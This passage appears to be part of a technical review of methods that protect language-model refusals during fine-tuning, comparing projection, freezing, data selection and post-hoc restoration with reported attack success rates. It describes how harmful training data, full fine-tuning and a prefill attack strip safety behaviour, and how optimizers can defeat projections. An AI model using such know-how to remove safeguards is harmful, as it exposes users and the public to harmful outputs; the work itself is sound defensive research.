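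The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, with different shares of harmful examples in the training data. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by task accuracy.

| Harmful share of data | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 / 24.6 | 2.4 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 26.0 |
| 5% | 40.8 / 27.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 1.2 / 28.6 |
| 10% | 56.0 / 23.8 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
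| 20% | 60.0 / 24.6 | 20.8 / 24.8 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

GuardSpace and AsFT were about equally safe on clean data, but GuardSpace was safer when the data contained harmful examples. Nearly all of this advantage came from the projector. With 10% harmful data, removing the projector raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised them only to 5.2%. On Gemma-2-9B, GuardSpace cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 2.8%. Its accuracy was slightly higher than plain LoRA's (70.2% versus 69.8%), but both were below the original model's 77.2%.

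An exact null space may not exist. If each of the 520 prompts has at least eight tokens, $X$ has at least 4,160 columns, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer input in this model. The method then has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes its guarantee approximate. More prompts give better coverage but leave fewer directions for learning. In the tests, harmful answers fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than 220, and accuracy stayed about the same.

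### Does safety have directions of its own?

Projection interferes little with useful work only if the directions that matter for refusals matter little for that work. Early evidence that this condition holds came from pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that removing about 3% of the weights destroyed much of a model's safety but left its general abilities largely intact.

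Fine-tuning can undo refusals by changing weights other than the ones refusals depend on. Kim, Won and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, then trained the others on a new task. The average attack success rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen and still 18.4% with half frozen. SN-Tune, an earlier method that protects "safety neurons", did worse than no protection on all six models in their main comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary full fine-tuning.

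WSR-Tune first rotates the inputs of each weight matrix to match the main directions of its activations on safety data. It then freezes the 10% of rotated weights with the largest safety gradients, a selection similar to the one a diagonal Fisher estimate would make. On the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, this gave a rate of 14.7%, lower than the rate from freezing half the weights in the original coordinates. The advantage was smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where rotation lowered the rate from 9.2% to 6.9% and task accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%. Safety therefore seems somewhat more concentrated in some coordinate systems than in others, but not cleanly separate in any of them.

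Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, tested the premise directly on five models. For each weight matrix, they found the leading directions of the difference between the aligned model and its base model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics data, harmful data or a mixture, and kept only the part of the update that lay within those directions. As a control, they did the same with random directions.

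The table shows what happened with the mixture, which was 20% harmful. The harmfulness score runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Aligned model | Random half kept | Leading half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths accuracy | 61% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
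| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

The leading directions generally affected both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness more than random ones did, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are sensitive to any kind of training and not specific to safety. But in all three models, keeping the leading half raised harmfulness by 0.12 more than keeping a random half did, while the extra gain in accuracy shrank from three points to none as the models got larger.

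They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The update from harmful data overlapped most with the update from mathematics data, not with the reversed alignment update. Activations showed a similar pattern. Those from two collections of harmful prompts overlapped no more consistently with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

These results are strong evidence against using the aligned-minus-base difference to identify safety directions, because that difference includes everything the model learned in chat training. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of safety directions, because the overlap measure compares only the subspaces that two sets of activations span, not where the activations lie within them. If harmful prompts all gave the activation $v$ and harmless prompts all gave $-v$, the overlap would be complete, yet a threshold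 along $v$ would separate them perfectly.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trimmed updates after training, when the model had already learned the task. A constraint during training lets the model learn the task in a different way. This may be why GuardSpace kept its task accuracy while removing nearly all the harm. That result would be surprising if safety and usefulness always shared the same directions.

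### Low-conflict data and low-rank updates

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by choosing the training data. They used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, then fine-tuned every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Extra safety training | Random examples | Least conflict, gradient similarity | Least conflict, second method |
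|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every rate stayed above 52%, so low conflict at the start isn't enough to preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict isn't the primary cause. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the gradient-similarity method lowered the rate by 9 to 29 points. Low similarity to one harmful gradient also doesn't rule out conflict with others.

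LoRA looked far more protective than full fine-tuning after a small amount of training. For the same model with no extra safety training, the attack success rate after training on 100 Alpaca examples was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%. LoRA chooses its directions without any information about safety, so its low rate after 100 examples probably reflects how little the model had changed. At the study's batch size, five passes take about 20 updates with 100 examples and nearly 800 with 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate with LoRA was only 9.1% after 5,000 examples, so how much safety is lost with more training depends on the model.

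The full fine-tuning runs used for comparison also did far more damage to Llama's general performance than LoRA did. After 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning had lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the score with LoRA was 65.3%.

### Fixed directions and turning directions

Springer and colleagues argue that fixed constraints fail because the curvature of the loss bends training back towards the sensitive directions. This is a serious objection to choosing low-conflict data, which affects only the initial direction of training, but it doesn't apply in the same way to projecting every update. If each step has no component along a fixed set of directions, the total movement along them is zero, however much the loss curves. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions change as the model's parameters change.

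The earlier example, in which the refusal logit is a constant plus $u \times w$, shows how. Both weights start at 1, the refusal probability is 0.9, and the sensitive direction is $(1, 1)$. A projection that permanently blocks this direction still allows $u$ to rise by $s$ while $w$ falls by $s$. The product becomes $1 - s^2$, so the logit doesn't change to first order, but at $s = 1.5$ the refusal probability is just below one half. If the procedure took a path of the same length in ten equal steps and recomputed the sensitive direction before each one, the logit would fall by only about 0.13 instead of 2.25, and the refusal probability would stay near 0.89.

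Updating the directions is therefore a good answer to the objection in principle, if the updates are frequent enough. SafeAnchor recomputes them only once per field, or about every 940 steps. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) refreshes its directions every fixed number of steps, but it does the reverse, protecting general abilities during safety training. A-GEM uses a fresh gradient on stored safety examples. However, directions computed from a model that has already lost some refusals protect its current rather than its original behavior. SafeAnchor's KL penalty has the same weakness because it compares the model with its state after the previous field.

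GuardSpace avoids the problem differently. If its null space is exact, no layer's output changes on the protected prompts. The next layer's inputs then stay the same too, so a fixed projector remains valid however far fine-tuning moves the weights. This holds only for the tokens used to build the projector. GuardSpace would preserve the first token of each refusal, where much of the decision to refuse is made, but not necessarily the rest of the answer or the response to a new kind of request.

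Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that limits on weights can't be enough because activations may still drift. But for a given prompt, the activations entering a layer can change only if weights in an earlier layer have changed. The argument therefore applies to methods that leave some layers unconstrained, including their own projection, which covers only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks. They also penalize changes in safety-related activation features. Finding those features requires training a separate network on about 100 million tokens.

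The optimizer can also undo a projection. Suppose the blocked direction is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the projected gradient is $(2, -1, -1)$, which has no component along it. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient, so the step is proportional to $(-1, 1, 1)$ and has a cosine of $1/3$ with the blocked direction. Projecting the final step instead of the gradient avoids this, as does building the projector into the model, which is GuardSpace's method. SafeAnchor's algorithm projects the gradient, and its experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam.

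### Restoring refusals after training

Another answer to turning directions is to let the model train freely and repair it afterwards. Bach and colleagues look for a weight change that makes harmful text less likely while barely affecting the new task:

$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful text, which the method tries to raise, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on data where the model's performance should stay the same. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the update in directions where that performance is sensitive. This resembles a natural gradient step with $H$ in place of the Fisher matrix. The method approximates $H^{-1}$ from successive gradients and changes only the LoRA parameters.

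After one pass of LoRA training on Dolly, restoration cut the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to 0% for Llama-2-7B. It also undid 8% to 14% of the improvement in the fine-tuning loss. Restoration helped less when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer. Under this attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time with restoration, compared with 78.4% without it and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

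Bach and colleagues explain their success by claiming that fine-tuning leaves the geometry of safety intact. Their main evidence is that losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning were correlated, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.995. But correlation doesn't detect a change that shifts every loss by the same amount. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the correlation would be 1, even if the model had stopped refusing.

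Repairing the model with ordinary training may be just as effective as blocking updates. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. General benchmark scores mostly held up, though one model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. Those benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which brief refusal training could easily increase. Any projection method should still have to outperform this simple baseline.

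### The trade-off in theory

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits for training that keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned model $\theta_0$. Let $G_s$ be the model's average KL divergence from ideal safe answers and $G_f$ its divergence from ideal task answers. If the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance, then

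$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_0) + L_s\,\epsilon$$

For the task, with gradient $g$ at the aligned model and curvature of at most $L_f$, they find

$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_0) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L_f}$$

The task result requires a step of length $\|g\|/L_f$, but the theorem doesn't state that the limit $\epsilon$ must allow one. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the guaranteed gain is $\epsilon\|g\| - \tfrac{1}{2}L_f\epsilon^2$, which goes to zero as the limit tightens. The trade-off for small steps therefore depends on how steep the safety loss is compared with the task loss.

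By the same reasoning, projection should help when it lowers $L_s$ but keeps most of the gradient. If training can move only in the allowed directions, $L_s$ becomes the steepness of the safety loss along those directions, and the gradient's length becomes $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\|g\|$. With an overlap $c$ of 0.1, the gradient loses only 0.5% of its length. If projection made the safety loss ten times less steep, the model could move ten times as far under the same safety limit. With an overlap near 1, projection would remove almost all of the gradient the model learns from.

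Their experiments support only part of this, and they didn't test any projection. A uniform penalty on distance limited task learning more than mixing in alignment data did, which is a reason not to penalize all directions equally. But the "alignment" data was Orca, a set of general instructions, so the experiments measured the loss of general instruction-following rather than of refusals.

The theory also implies that the loss of capability can be avoided. When developers train on safety data alongside the task data, the upper bound on lost capability is a sum over only the prompts that appear in both datasets, so it is zero if the datasets share no prompts. This assumes that the model can represent the ideal answers to both sets of prompts exactly, which real models can't.

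### What projection requires in practice

The memory needed to store directions depends on the type of fine-tuning. With SafeAnchor's LoRA settings, one direction across all the adapted matrices of Llama-2-7B takes about 67 MB at 32 bits. With full fine-tuning, one direction takes 28 GB, so ten directions per matrix would need 280 GB. A GuardSpace projector for a square weight matrix is as large as the matrix itself, regardless of how many prompts it protects. SafeAnchor's projection added 17.8% to the time of each training step, and computing the eigenvectors took about 12 minutes per field.

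Most of the methods also need safety data that covers the requests the model should refuse. AsFT avoids this but needs the base model's weights, which developers don't always release. GuardSpace got similar results with projectors built from several collections of harmful prompts, which is encouraging, but those prompts were all in English and of familiar kinds.

The constraint works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply it even when a customer's data contains harmful examples. GuardSpace's results with poisoned data are most relevant to this case. Once a developer has released the weights, anyone can fine-tune them without the projector.
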